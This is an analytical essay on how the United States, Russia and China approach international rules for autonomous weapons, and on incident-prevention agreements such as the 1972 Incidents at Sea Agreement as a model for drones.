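At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, the United States attended but declined to endorse the joint declaration on military AI. Pandey (2026) reports in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* that only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed it during the summit. The other states on Spain's list of endorsers added their names later. Several delegates said tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, according to Waldersee's (2026) Reuters report, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Because the declaration was voluntary,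 an objection to binding law does not easily explain the American refusal.

Just Security's preview of the summit, *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, reported that the United States would participate less actively than before and attributed this to a wider policy change. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and allows "any lawful use" of AI. The administration said it voted against the UN's military AI resolution in October 2025 because the text risked creating "a global governance regime".

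The United States does not appear to have formally withdrawn from the Political Declaration. Its 2025 submission to the UN on military AI still cited the declaration with approval and called the American approach "the gold standard for the rest of the world". The declaration had also led to a plenary meeting and working groups, but according to Just Security that process stopped when the administration changed in 2025.

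This episode is evidence against relying on voluntary rules, because a new president could let the process lapse without announcing anything. Governments leave treaties too, as five decided to do with the landmine ban, but those five had to give notice and explain their reasons. The American position on a treaty has since hardened. In 2024 the United States wrote that the time was not right for negotiations. A year later it promised to resist restrictions that would hold back legitimate innovation. Before the GGE's final session in September 2026, it formally asked at least six governments to back its view of the draft text, according to Defense News' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026).

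### The Russian case

Russia told the Secretary-General in 2024 that it saw no convincing reason to restrict autonomous weapons or adapt humanitarian law to them. It argued that existing rules already forbid indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, and that the official who gives a weapon its mission is responsible for the result. The American argument is similar on these points, but Russia also considers non-binding "rules of behaviour" premature and rejects the voluntary route that Washington used to promote. It would leave legal reviews of new weapons entirely to each state, and points out that the 1977 protocol does not require anyone to publish them. Other governments then have to take Russia's word that it follows the law. In 2019 Russia also withdrew its recognition of the international commission that can investigate serious violations of that protocol.

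Russia also argues that states cannot regulate weapons they have not defined. Its own very narrow definition covers a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carries out missions without any operator involvement. The Phalanx would fall outside it, because the crew switches the gun on and can stop it. An attack drone that explodes on its target might fall outside it too, if Russia counts such a drone as ordnance. Russia opposes putting existing highly automated weapons into a special category for restrictions, arguing that automation makes them accurate enough to comply with the law.

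Russia's argument that states cannot agree on what autonomous weapons are lost much of its force in September 2026, when the GGE adopted its characterization of them with Russia's consent. According to a United Nations transcript of the session, the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. Russia can still argue that the characterization is only a working description and would not bind anyone negotiating a treaty.

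Russia accepts human control in principle. In its 2024 submission, it calls such control an important constraint and says that an operator, or a higher-level control system, should be able to intervene and switch a weapon off. But it objects to making control a separate legal standard that other states could apply to Russian weapons. In its view, each government should choose its own methods, which may include limits on targets, duration and area, as well as testing and "increased reliability". The ICRC proposes several of the same measures but would make them obligatory.

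If reliability counts as a form of human control, a drone that no person supervises could be under human control simply because its engineers built it well. In a 2025 paper on military AI, Russia also rejected "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" as concepts with no general relation to law, although the same paper again lists reliability among the means of control. The two positions are compatible only if a state may claim that its weapons are reliable but others may not demand that they be.

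The dispute over control has been partly settled by compromise. The GGE's report still says that human judgement and control are necessary for complying with the law. Turkey, which also opposes a treaty, stated for the record that it understands such phrases to create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. Under that reading, Russia could accept the wording without changing its practice.

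Russia shares the American view that autonomous weapons can reduce mistakes. Unusually, its submissions also list an operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" among the sources of harm that machines can reduce, along with the operator's errors and mental or physical state. Prejudice can lead a soldier to kill civilians, but moral attitudes also lead soldiers to refuse unlawful orders, which an autonomous weapon cannot do.

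Russia insists that states should discuss these weapons only in the CCW. It voted against the General Assembly's 2024 resolution because it saw the planned New York consultations as the start of a rival process, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). In the statement, Russia praises the GGE for including the main countries that develop the technology and for balancing humanitarian concerns against defence. Russia has also called the REAIM summits "destructive" because they leave out some of those countries, including Russia. The United States also opposes rival negotiations, but it said in 2024 that regional conferences and the General Assembly could help states understand each other.

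Rules written without Russia would probably not restrain it, but Russia also has a veto in the forum it prefers. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2022) reports that Russia and India tried that year to keep non-governmental groups out of the discussions, which is hard to reconcile with Russia's praise for the GGE as open to all.

### What outsiders infer from the war in Ukraine

None of these Russian papers mentions the war in Ukraine, but many outsiders suspect the war explains Russia's position. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, says Russia, like the United States, wants more freedom to develop such weapons. The New York Times reported in 2026 that Russia was testing and deploying drones in Ukraine that can identify and strike targets without a final human decision, according to Common Dreams' *Rights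 Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty*. In July one of these drones hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Jamming gives Russia a strong motive to use such drones, because a drone that finds its own target does not need a radio link to its operator.

The link between these drones and Russian diplomacy is an inference, and it rests on disputed facts. Experts told the German news agency DPA in November 2026 that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Russia already opposed a ban in 2021, before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the war cannot be the original reason for its opposition. More plausibly, the war has given Russia more to lose from a ban, because it would now have to give up weapons it is using or close to using.

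### Whether autonomy can make a crisis safer

Both governments deny that autonomous weapons necessarily make war more likely. Russia objects to UN resolutions that focus on the dangers and expects the weapons to reduce miscalculation. The United States, in its 2024 submission, calls it "premature" to conclude that the weapons will cause escalation, because responsible states have used them for many years without causing it. It adds that an automatic defence can protect a population from incoming missiles and so give leaders time to consider their response. Destroying an uncrewed vessel also kills no crew, so its owner has no deaths to avenge.

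An incident in June 2019 supports the last point, though more for uncrewed weapons in general than for autonomous ones. After Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz, President Trump prepared strikes and then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Players in some war games have likewise retaliated less for a lost drone than for a lost crew. People on the ground were piloting the American drone. Its loss mattered less because nobody was on board, which would have been true whether a person or a program was flying it.

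Autonomy matters more to an argument about survivable forces, which an enemy cannot destroy in a first strike. A government that expects to lose its missiles in an attack may fire them early. If it could scatter its weapons among many small uncrewed vessels, it could wait, and those vessels would need some autonomy to keep working when the enemy jammed their radios. This would improve crisis stability if both sides used their vessels to protect themselves. But vessels that can hide for months can also follow enemy submarines, which would revive the danger that Posen saw in NATO's Arctic operations. Automatic missile defences have a similar drawback, since they give one government time to think but may convince its rival that its own retaliation would fail.

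The record of safe use is also weak evidence of what would happen if two swarms met in a crisis, as in Altmann and Sauer's example. Most of the autonomous weapons in long service protect ships and bases against missiles, and they have rarely faced a rival's autonomous weapons.

The United States accepts that a careless state could cause unintended escalation by deploying a badly designed or poorly tested weapon, or one that its operators do not understand. It concludes that prudent use can address the risk and that no specific new arms control is necessary. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 2021 commission's fear that Russia and China would test less rigorously. If the commission was right, American crews may face badly tested Russian or Chinese weapons, and American testing would not make those weapons safer.

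## China's position: support for a ban on a narrow class of weapons

Unlike the United States and Russia, China says it would accept a treaty banning some autonomous weapons. But the ban it has described covers only weapons that hardly any army would want, and China would leave the rest to national rules. One explanation is that Beijing wants to protect its own weapons programmes. Another is that its concern about human control is sincere, because Chinese officers distrust machines they might be unable to stop.

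### The five traits of an "unacceptable" weapon

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. This resembles the ICRC's two-tier approach, but China would prohibit much less, because the paper suggests a legal ban only on weapons that have all five of the traits it lists.

A loitering munition shows how the definition works. It is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. China bought one type, the Israeli Harpy, in the 1990s to attack radars. Suppose an army has a similar munition, but an operator can call off the attack by radio.

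| Trait | What China means by it | Does the munition have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive, and the means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Debatable: nobody has to act, but the operator can |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop the weapon once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No: it attacks only radars |
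| Evolution | Learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No: its software is fixed |

The ban would cover only weapons that attack indiscriminately, teach themselves new behaviour and cannot be switched off. The abort function is enough to exclude the munition, which would fall outside the ban even without it because it attacks only radars and its software does not learn. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would add little to it. The ICRC, by contrast, would prohibit a drone that kept learning during its mission even if its operator could switch it off.

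China's two categories, acceptable and unacceptable weapons, also leave a gap. China requires that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon "at any time". If an enemy jams a munition's radio link, the operator can no longer stop it, and it then fits neither category. China describes its list of unacceptable traits as open-ended, but adding a sixth trait would narrow the ban rather than close the gap, because a weapon must have every trait to be banned.

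The GGE's September 2026 characterization covers far more weapons than the class China would ban. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair said it includes weapons that choose their own targets within a class, such as radar-hunting munitions. The chair distinguished this from an attack on a specific group of targets that officers have picked, such as a particular formation. China could join the consensus on this text without changing its position on a ban, because the text describes the weapons under discussion and does not prohibit all of them.

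China models its proposal on the CCW's pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers. A ban that requires no state to give anything up is easier to agree on, and states could widen it later. But it would do little to prevent unintended escalation, because a patrol drone that sank a rival's ship by mistake would still be a lawful weapon as long as it could be switched off.

The rules for acceptable weapons would therefore matter more. China wants these weapons to be secure, reliable and always under human control, and it supports exchanging case studies and holding workshops on how to reduce the risks. But each country would choose its own measures, much as Russia proposes. China also sees no humanitarian concern in autonomy that plays no part in killing, such as a reconnaissance drone's. That is reasonable in a humanitarian treaty, but an unarmed drone that strays over a rival's missile base could still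 cause inadvertent escalation.

### How the position changed from 2016 to 2026

China's earlier arguments resembled those of today's campaigners. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), China doubted that autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians and denied that they could judge whether an attack was proportionate. It also warned that they would make war cheaper and therefore more frequent. The United States and Russia rely on national reviews of new weapons, but China thought such reviews could not solve these problems because they differ from state to state and their findings are not legally binding, so it supported a binding protocol.

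On 13 April 2018 the Chinese delegation in Geneva announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) counted China among 26 states that supported a ban. But the delegation stressed that the ban would cover only use, so armies could still develop and build the weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol likewise banned only the use of chemical weapons, and several countries kept large stocks of gas in case an enemy broke the rule. A similar ban on autonomous weapons would leave each government worrying about its rivals' stockpiles.

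The analyst Elsa Kania (2018) noted in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that China had released another paper days before this announcement. That paper already contained the five traits but omitted the 2016 call for a protocol. China's diplomats were thus asking for a ban just as their government narrowed the class of weapons such a ban might cover.

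In December 2021 Ambassador Li Song presented China's first position paper on military AI to the CCW's review conference, according to CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021). China (2021) asked governments to keep weapons under human control, to try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time, and to avoid the "premature use" of technologies that may have serious consequences. The paper did not propose to ban any weapon, but China returned to the idea of a ban the following year in the working paper on unacceptable weapons.

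By 2025 China had attached a condition to its support. In an October statement published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it backed negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". This wording lets Beijing favour a treaty in principle while deciding for itself when talks should start. A month later the government issued a white paper on arms control. In the passage on military AI, the ministry again called for human control but not for a ban. The government also promised not to enter an AI arms race, but said it would modernise its forces in line with global military trends.

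China used broader language in May 2026 at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence conference in Singapore. The head of its delegation, Meng Xiangqing, said China opposes both the development and the use of lethal "intelligent" weapons that lack human control, according to *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Read literally, this goes further than the 2018 proposal, which allowed development. But Meng was answering a question rather than proposing a treaty text, and he repeated that a binding instrument must wait until conditions are mature.

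In November 2026 The Guardian listed China among the states that had expressed support for a new protocol or readiness to accept one, according to RBC-Ukraine and Antena 3. Weeks earlier, China had abstained when the First Committee urged states to negotiate. The two positions are compatible if China wants a treaty only within the CCW. The report does not identify which weapons China would let a protocol prohibit, so China may still have meant weapons with its five traits. Expressing readiness also carried little risk for China, because Russia was already blocking a mandate to negotiate at the conference.

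### Beijing's reasons

China's most consistent argument is that people must remain in control of weapons and responsible for what the weapons do. President Xi repeated the point about control when he met President Trump in November 2026, according to Rediff (2026). China has been less consistent about what control requires. In 2016 it rejected "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as too vague and asked for a strict definition of the human role. Ten years later it joined the consensus on the GGE's phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", even though that phrase is hardly more precise.

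In the 2021 paper, Beijing also asked countries, especially major ones, not to pursue "absolute military advantage" because doing so could lead to miscalculation, destroy trust and escalate conflicts. Li Song added that China opposes using AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty, according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. He was probably thinking of the United States. In the 2025 white paper, the government criticises "a certain country" for seeking absolute security through missile defence.

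The argument has some merit, since an advantage large enough to disarm a rival would undermine crisis stability. But nobody has said how large an advantage must be to count as absolute. The principle restrains whichever country is ahead and lets China keep building weapons until it catches up.

China prefers to make rules in the United Nations. In the white paper it rejects "discriminatory and exclusive" rules written by groups of countries, which helps explain why it stayed out of the American-led Political Declaration. That objection does not fully explain why China refused to endorse the REAIM document in 2026, since the United States refused too. In Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, a commentator named Jin argues that both governments declined because they feared rivals would break the rules while they kept them, and because they saw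 little value in such general provisions.

China prefers to discuss autonomous weapons in the CCW. Its *Working paper* (2025) to the convention's members called the CCW the most appropriate forum and emphasised consensus. The General Assembly includes more countries, but China has no veto there. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, reads the white paper as a bid to shape new security rules and to challenge American behaviour more forcefully. The CCW suits that purpose because China can block a text there.

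Chinese papers also call for both restraint in weapons and access to technology. The 2021 paper opposes "man-made barriers" in science and technology, and the white paper calls on governments to remove them. These barriers probably include American limits on the sale of advanced chips, which have civilian uses but which a Chinese army would also want for autonomous weapons.

### Protecting programmes or fearing loss of control

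Kania argued in 2018 that a ban on such extreme weapons could implicitly legitimise all others, even fully autonomous ones. She contrasted China's five traits with a definition from a 2011 dictionary of military terms used by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The dictionary defines an artificially intelligent weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A munition that recognised tanks by camera would meet this definition, with or without an abort function. The difference shows that PLA writers recognised a much larger class of weapons than Chinese diplomats proposed to prohibit. It does not prove bad faith, because a dictionary describes a whole field and a ban need cover only part of it.

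China's behaviour is some further evidence that it wants to protect its programmes. On the day of the 2018 announcement, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. Esper spoke for a rival government, though, and advertisements often exaggerate. Kania also pointed to the PLA's idea of "legal warfare", using law to restrict an opponent and justify one's own side. On this view, China may have supported a ban partly to pressure democracies, whose governments are more sensitive to public opinion.

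But Kania also doubted that the PLA would release fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield. She thought the technology was too immature and unreliable, and that Chinese commanders highly valued centralised control. She reasoned that an army reluctant to let its own officers use their initiative would be even more reluctant with machines. The PLA also answers to the Communist Party, which expects it to keep the party in power. A weapon that disobeyed would be a much bigger problem than the Chinese chatbot Kania mentioned, which went offline after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the party.

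Distrust of officers could also make machines more attractive. Since 2015, Chinese military newspapers have complained of "five incapables", meaning that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. A general who believes this may prefer software that follows his plan exactly, provided he can rely on it. Kania found the PLA fairly comfortable with having people supervise a weapon and be able to step in, rather than approve each attack.

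The government expresses similar worries about control in the white paper, which calls for human control "to prevent unauthorized actions", a quality control system and a way to respond to risks. Meng warned at the Shangri-La Dialogue that letting algorithms decide matters of life and death could lead to loss of control. However, these statements were addressed to foreigners, and Kania inferred officers' attitudes mainly from the PLA's command culture. The government's papers of 2021, 2022 and 2025 show that Beijing considers reliability important, but they do not specify the tests a weapon must pass or the error rate that would disqualify it.

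How long any distrust of autonomous weapons lasts among Chinese officers depends partly on its source. A 2020 paper on China from the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, described autonomous engagement as "usually the last option" because the weapons still had little intelligence. It predicted that autonomous combat between weapons would become commonplace as sensors and algorithms improved. If officers are cautious only because the technology is immature, their caution will fade. Caution that comes from the party's insistence on control may last longer, even after the weapons perform well in trials.

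Both explanations could be true, since an army can be careful with its weapons and still not want foreigners to restrict them. Proposing a ban on any autonomous weapon that people cannot stop, whether or not it has the other four traits, could show which motive is stronger for China. An army worried about losing control would give up little by agreeing, but one that wanted to keep such weapons would insist that the ban cover only weapons with all five traits. A refusal would be weaker evidence than acceptance, because China might doubt that the United States would comply.

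The behavior of Chinese drones that lose contact with their operators would be more revealing. If the PLA mainly fears losing control, it should program them to return, land or destroy themselves, even though jamming would then defeat many attacks. If it mainly wants to keep its options open, more of them should continue and choose targets on their own. Exported drones offer some evidence because foreign buyers and their enemies can examine them, but the PLA may program its own drones differently. Delaying a promising weapon after poor trials would also be evidence of genuine caution, but outsiders would rarely learn of the delay.

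## The case for narrow risk-reduction measures between rivals

Some American analysts think rivals should first try to prevent accidents between their autonomous systems, whether or not they ever limit their arsenals. These analysts propose confidence-building measures, such as rules on how close a drone may come to a warship. A government that distrusts its rivals' promises about weapons might still accept such measures, because every side gains from avoiding an unintended war.

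### The 2021 commission's proposals

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made an official case for narrow risk-reduction measures in "Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare," chapter 4 of its 2021 final report. The commission opposed a global ban partly because states had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was, and a clear definition might restrict weapons that the United States already had. It also thought nobody could verify a ban, since inspectors would need to read the software in a rival's weapons at short notice. It expected that the United States and its allies would honor a ban while Russia and China only promised to. If the allies joined without the United States, their forces might find it harder to fight alongside American ones.

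Part of this argument is now out of date, because the GGE agreed on a characterization of autonomous weapons in September 2026. The worry about existing American weapons remains. The commission also observed that no ally with a mutual defence agreement had supported a ban, but Belgium, a NATO member, was among the states that proposed negotiations in 2026.

The commission still took the danger of escalation seriously. It feared that competition would push governments to field untested systems and to prefer designs that react quickly, which would leave officers less time to supervise them. A crisis could then escalate because a system malfunctioned, because two systems interacted in a way that nobody had tested, or because a person or a machine misread a signal. American testing could not prevent all of these failures, so the commission wanted to raise several proposals with Moscow and Beijing:

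- A public commitment that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons.
- Talks on AI and crisis stability, covering military doctrine, the need for thorough testing and the ways a conventional war might escalate quickly. Washington already had a suitable dialogue with Moscow, but Beijing had resisted one for nearly a decade.
- An "international autonomous incidents agreement" with rules of conduct for autonomous military systems.
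- "Automated escalation tripwires", which would stop a system from escalating in specified situations unless a person intervened.

The commission also considered sharing safety technology. It cited permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and wrote that the United States had shared them with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. The commission was not sure that AI had an equivalent. Unlike a lock on a nuclear weapon, software that keeps a drone under control may also make the drone a better weapon.

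The commission expected Russia and China to break a ban but still wanted a commitment from them on nuclear weapons. It explained that each country would have less reason to build a risky automated launch system if it were confident that the others were not building one. The commission called this a prisoner's dilemma, but in that game each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. Its description better fits an assurance game, in which each player prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. Promises are more useful in an assurance game, even if nobody can verify them, because neither side wants to cheat. Whether a rule about drones would work as well depends on which game the rivals are playing.

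### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The commission's model for an autonomous incidents agreement was a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the 1960s their ships had bumped each other, and their aircraft had flown low over each other's fleets and staged mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes over the American carrier Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew (Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). Washington had proposed talks two months earlier, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. The US Navy secretary and the commander of the Soviet navy signed the agreement in May 1972.

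The agreement regulated how the two fleets behaved near each other but did not limit their size or weapons. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, ships had to avoid collisions and keep out of the other side's formations. A ship spying on another had to keep a safe distance. Captains could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights on their bridges, and pilots could not perform aerobatics over them. Each side usually gave three to five days' notice of dangerous activities.

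Ships also exchanged coded signals, so captains did not need to speak each other's language. A later US Navy instruction, described in FAS's *Incidents at Sea*, lists "UY2" for a ship preparing missile exercises and "ZL3" for a signal received but not understood.

The navies passed information about incidents through their attachés in the two capitals and met every year to review the agreement. The first review led to a 1973 protocol that also banned mock attacks on non-military ships. In June 2016 the US Navy used the annual meeting to complain about aggressive Russian flights near its ships, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016). These meetings let naval officers discuss a near-collision as a question of seamanship, which is easier to settle than a public quarrel between governments.

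Within two years, incidents had fallen from a hundred a year to forty, according to Pedrozo. He also credits the agreement with helping to prevent serious incidents during the 1973 Yom Kippur War, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean. Relations were generally improving in those years, which might explain part of the fall. But in 1985, after several years of much worse relations, Navy Secretary John Lehman said incidents were still "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, according to FAS. That makes it more likely that the rules themselves helped.

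The rules on ship handling helped less when a government wanted a confrontation. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships that were asserting a right to pass through waters Moscow claimed in the Black Sea. The rules could not resolve the legal disagreement over passage, which the two governments settled the following year with a joint statement.

### What changes when nobody is aboard

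The 1972 agreement defines a warship as having a crew under naval discipline, and it covers only manned aircraft. Rivals would therefore need at least to extend these definitions before applying it to drones.

They would also have to make its rules more exact. A captain can judge what it means to stay "well clear" of a carrier that is launching aircraft, but a programmer has to define it in terms a drone can measure. Suppose two navies agree that their uncrewed boats will turn away from any ship within 500 metres. Either navy could then drive the other's boat out of a disputed bay by steering a ship towards it. A boat programmed to hold its course instead would risk a collision. A human captain might hold course for a while, signal, and then give way once he had made his point.

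Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made a similar point in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington. They wrote that a human officer can follow an instruction to defend his country's claims without starting a war, but that no AI system then available could understand such broad guidance. Newer systems can discuss such an instruction fluently, but that does not prove that the software steering a patrol boat would apply it well in a confrontation.

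Signals have a similar problem. An uncrewed boat could transmit "ZL3" whenever it could not interpret a message, but the other ship's crew would still not know what the boat was going to do next. An officer ashore could answer if the boat relayed the message and nobody was jamming the link.

Both sides also have less reason to be careful when a vessel has no crew. Its owner risks only equipment in a collision, not sailors, and a rival may feel freer to interfere with it. In December 2016 the Chinese navy took an American underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines and returned it five days later. Seizing a ship with a crew would have caused a far worse crisis.

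Software has some advantages over human crews. It will not fly low over a carrier to show off, as a pilot might, and it can keep to an agreed distance all night. If the annual review finds a fault, engineers can correct it in every boat of the same type, but until they do, all of those boats may break the same rule.

### The proposed measures and their costs

Horowitz and Scharre examined several measures for autonomous systems without advocating any particular one. Scharre had earlier led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

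Under an autonomous incidents agreement, each party would program its craft to follow common rules and would consult the other's military about problems. One rule might forbid a drone to fire unless it had been fired at. If both sides obeyed, two patrols could meet without starting a battle even if no officer was watching. Such rules would reduce the danger of unexpected interactions between systems. They would also be easier to check than a limit on autonomy, because a rival can watch what a drone does without reading its code.

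Under this rule, a drone might be destroyed before it could shoot. The rule also depends on the drone detecting attacks correctly. If its software mistook a flash of sunlight for a missile launch, as in Altmann and Sauer's example of two swarms, the drone would open fire even though its software was applying the rule. Governments may also abandon rules that put their forces at a disadvantage. As Horowitz and Scharre recall, the old law on capturing merchant ships required warships to provide for the crews' safety. A submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to attack, and in the First World War navies began sinking ships without warning.

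A party could also mark its autonomous craft with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal. In a crisis, a captain who saw the mark would know that a drone's sudden turn might come from its software and not be an officer's threat. But a radio signal reveals the craft's position, and a mark showing that nobody is aboard may encourage a rival to seize the craft. The mark may also mislead, because many craft can switch between remote control and autonomous operation, and a navy could leave its marks on while a person was secretly steering. Horowitz and Scharre think a mark that people trust but misunderstand could be as dangerous as no mark.

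Geographic limits would keep autonomous craft out of agreed areas, such as a demilitarised zone or the airspace around a civilian flight path. This is the simplest way to prevent unexpected encounters. But the riskiest places are usually those that both sides claim, and a government that withdraws its drones may appear to be giving up its claim.

The report suggests exclusive economic zones, which extend up to 200 nautical miles from a country's coast, as possible off-limits areas for autonomous craft. Washington would find this suggestion particularly hard to accept. China objects to American military surveillance in its zone, while the United States insists that the law of the sea permits it, so an American promise to keep autonomous craft out would give China part of what it wants. Smaller areas around particular reefs or bases might be easier to negotiate.

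Under a notification measure, a navy would tell its rival when it planned to send autonomous craft into a disputed area, and if one of them fired, the two militaries would use a hotline to establish whether anyone had ordered it. This would help when the victim is deciding whether to retaliate, which is the point at which an accident can turn into escalation. But a navy would have to reveal some of its deployments in advance, and it might not know whether anyone had ordered the craft to fire until engineers had recovered its logs. It could also lie, which an article in Lawfare, an American national security publication, argues is easier when a technology gives little evidence of its owner's intentions, and easier still when there are no agreed rules that other governments could accuse the liar of breaking.

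Each party would promise that a human would make every decision to launch nuclear weapons. It might also promise not to put them on uncrewed bombers or submarines. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre knew of no country that had deployed nuclear-armed uncrewed craft of either kind, though Russian officers had raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber. These promises would stop a software fault from leading directly to a nuclear strike.

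The promise about launch decisions would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automatic one called Perimeter. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might feel safer with a dead hand and be less likely to launch on an ambiguous warning. A country with vulnerable forces would therefore give up the most by making the promise. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues that countries confident they can retaliate have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in this area. Countries that already keep humans in charge would give up very little, which helps explain why the United States and China could affirm human control over nuclear use in 2024.

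Few people have worked on these ideas in detail. The charity Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study an autonomous incidents agreement. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, one participant at a workshop for the project guessed that the group had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems than everyone before them combined.

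### The American record with China

The United States and China have tried weaker versions of the 1972 agreement. In January 1998 they signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provided for meetings about safety at sea but set no detailed rules like those of 1972. This was partly an American choice. Pedrozo, who worked on the negotiations at the Pentagon, writes that officials in Washington consistently rejected calls for a fuller agreement.

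The first serious test came on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about seventy miles from Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, where China held its crew for eleven days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, tried for hours to telephone Chinese officials, but they did not take his calls. The two militaries held a special meeting under the 1998 agreement in September, five months after the collision.

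Adding telephone lines did not solve this problem. The United States and China set up a line between their presidents in 1998 and agreed on one between their defence ministries in 2008. In August 2022 China cancelled talks between senior commanders and meetings under the 1998 agreement to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China refused. The countries' top generals did not speak again until December 2023, a month after their presidents agreed to restore military contacts.

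The telephones presumably worked each time. One common explanation for the silence is that Chinese officers cannot speak until the party leadership has decided what to say. Another is that Beijing treats military contact as a favour that it can withdraw in protest. Either practice would make a hotline much less useful after an incident between drones, when the victim may have only minutes to decide how to respond. The AI incident channel that Washington announced in 2026 may have the same problem. Rivals could reduce it by letting duty officers exchange basic facts, such as whether a drone had lost contact with its operator, without asking their leaders first.

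Rules of conduct have done somewhat better than hotlines, because captains can follow them without calling their capitals. In December 2013 the USS Cowpens swerved to avoid hitting a Chinese warship that had crossed its path about 100 yards away, according to Stars and Stripes' *Agreement signed on guidelines for unplanned maritime encounters* (2014). Four months later, Pacific navies including those of the United States, China and Russia adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. It covers safe distances and what crews should say to each other by radio. China had opposed earlier drafts because it thought they might acquire legal force, and the final code is not binding. In November 2014 the United States and China added non-binding rules of behaviour for encounters between them at sea, which they extended to aircraft a year later.

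NDTV later reported that American military officials credited the new rules with helping to prevent further incidents as severe as the one involving the Cowpens. But dangerous encounters have continued, as Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge. When the code was new, a US Navy official quoted in gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts* expected little from it, because a navy that intends to cause trouble will do so "no matter what".

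Pedrozo argued in 2012 that even a full copy of the 1972 agreement would fail with China. The Soviet Union shared the American interest in sailing freely across the oceans, but China disputes the American reading of the law of the sea. Most of the harassment of American ships between 2005 and 2009 also came from Chinese civilian agencies, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not have covered. In March 2009, for example, two cargo ships directed by Chinese government vessels tried to snag the USNS Impeccable's towed cable and then stopped in front of the ship.

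He also thought an agreement would give China's navy a status it did not deserve. That argument is weaker now, since China had no aircraft carrier in service when he wrote and now has three. But his point about civilian vessels matters even more for drones. A coast guard or a fishing company can operate an uncrewed boat as easily as a navy can, so an agreement on incidents involving autonomous craft would have to cover every craft acting on a government's behalf.

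There has been some Chinese interest in such measures. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, called for confidence-building measures with the United States on matters including military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

### Whether such measures legitimise the weapons or encourage risk

Supporters of a ban have reason to worry that regulating autonomous weapons would make them seem normal. About fifty states rejected a weak protocol on cluster munitions in 2011 for much the same reason. A commentary in Just Security also criticised the 2021 commission for concentrating on the risk that unpredictable weapons could cause escalation, when their unpredictability also endangers civilians. An agreement between two navies would not protect villagers from a mistaken drone attack.

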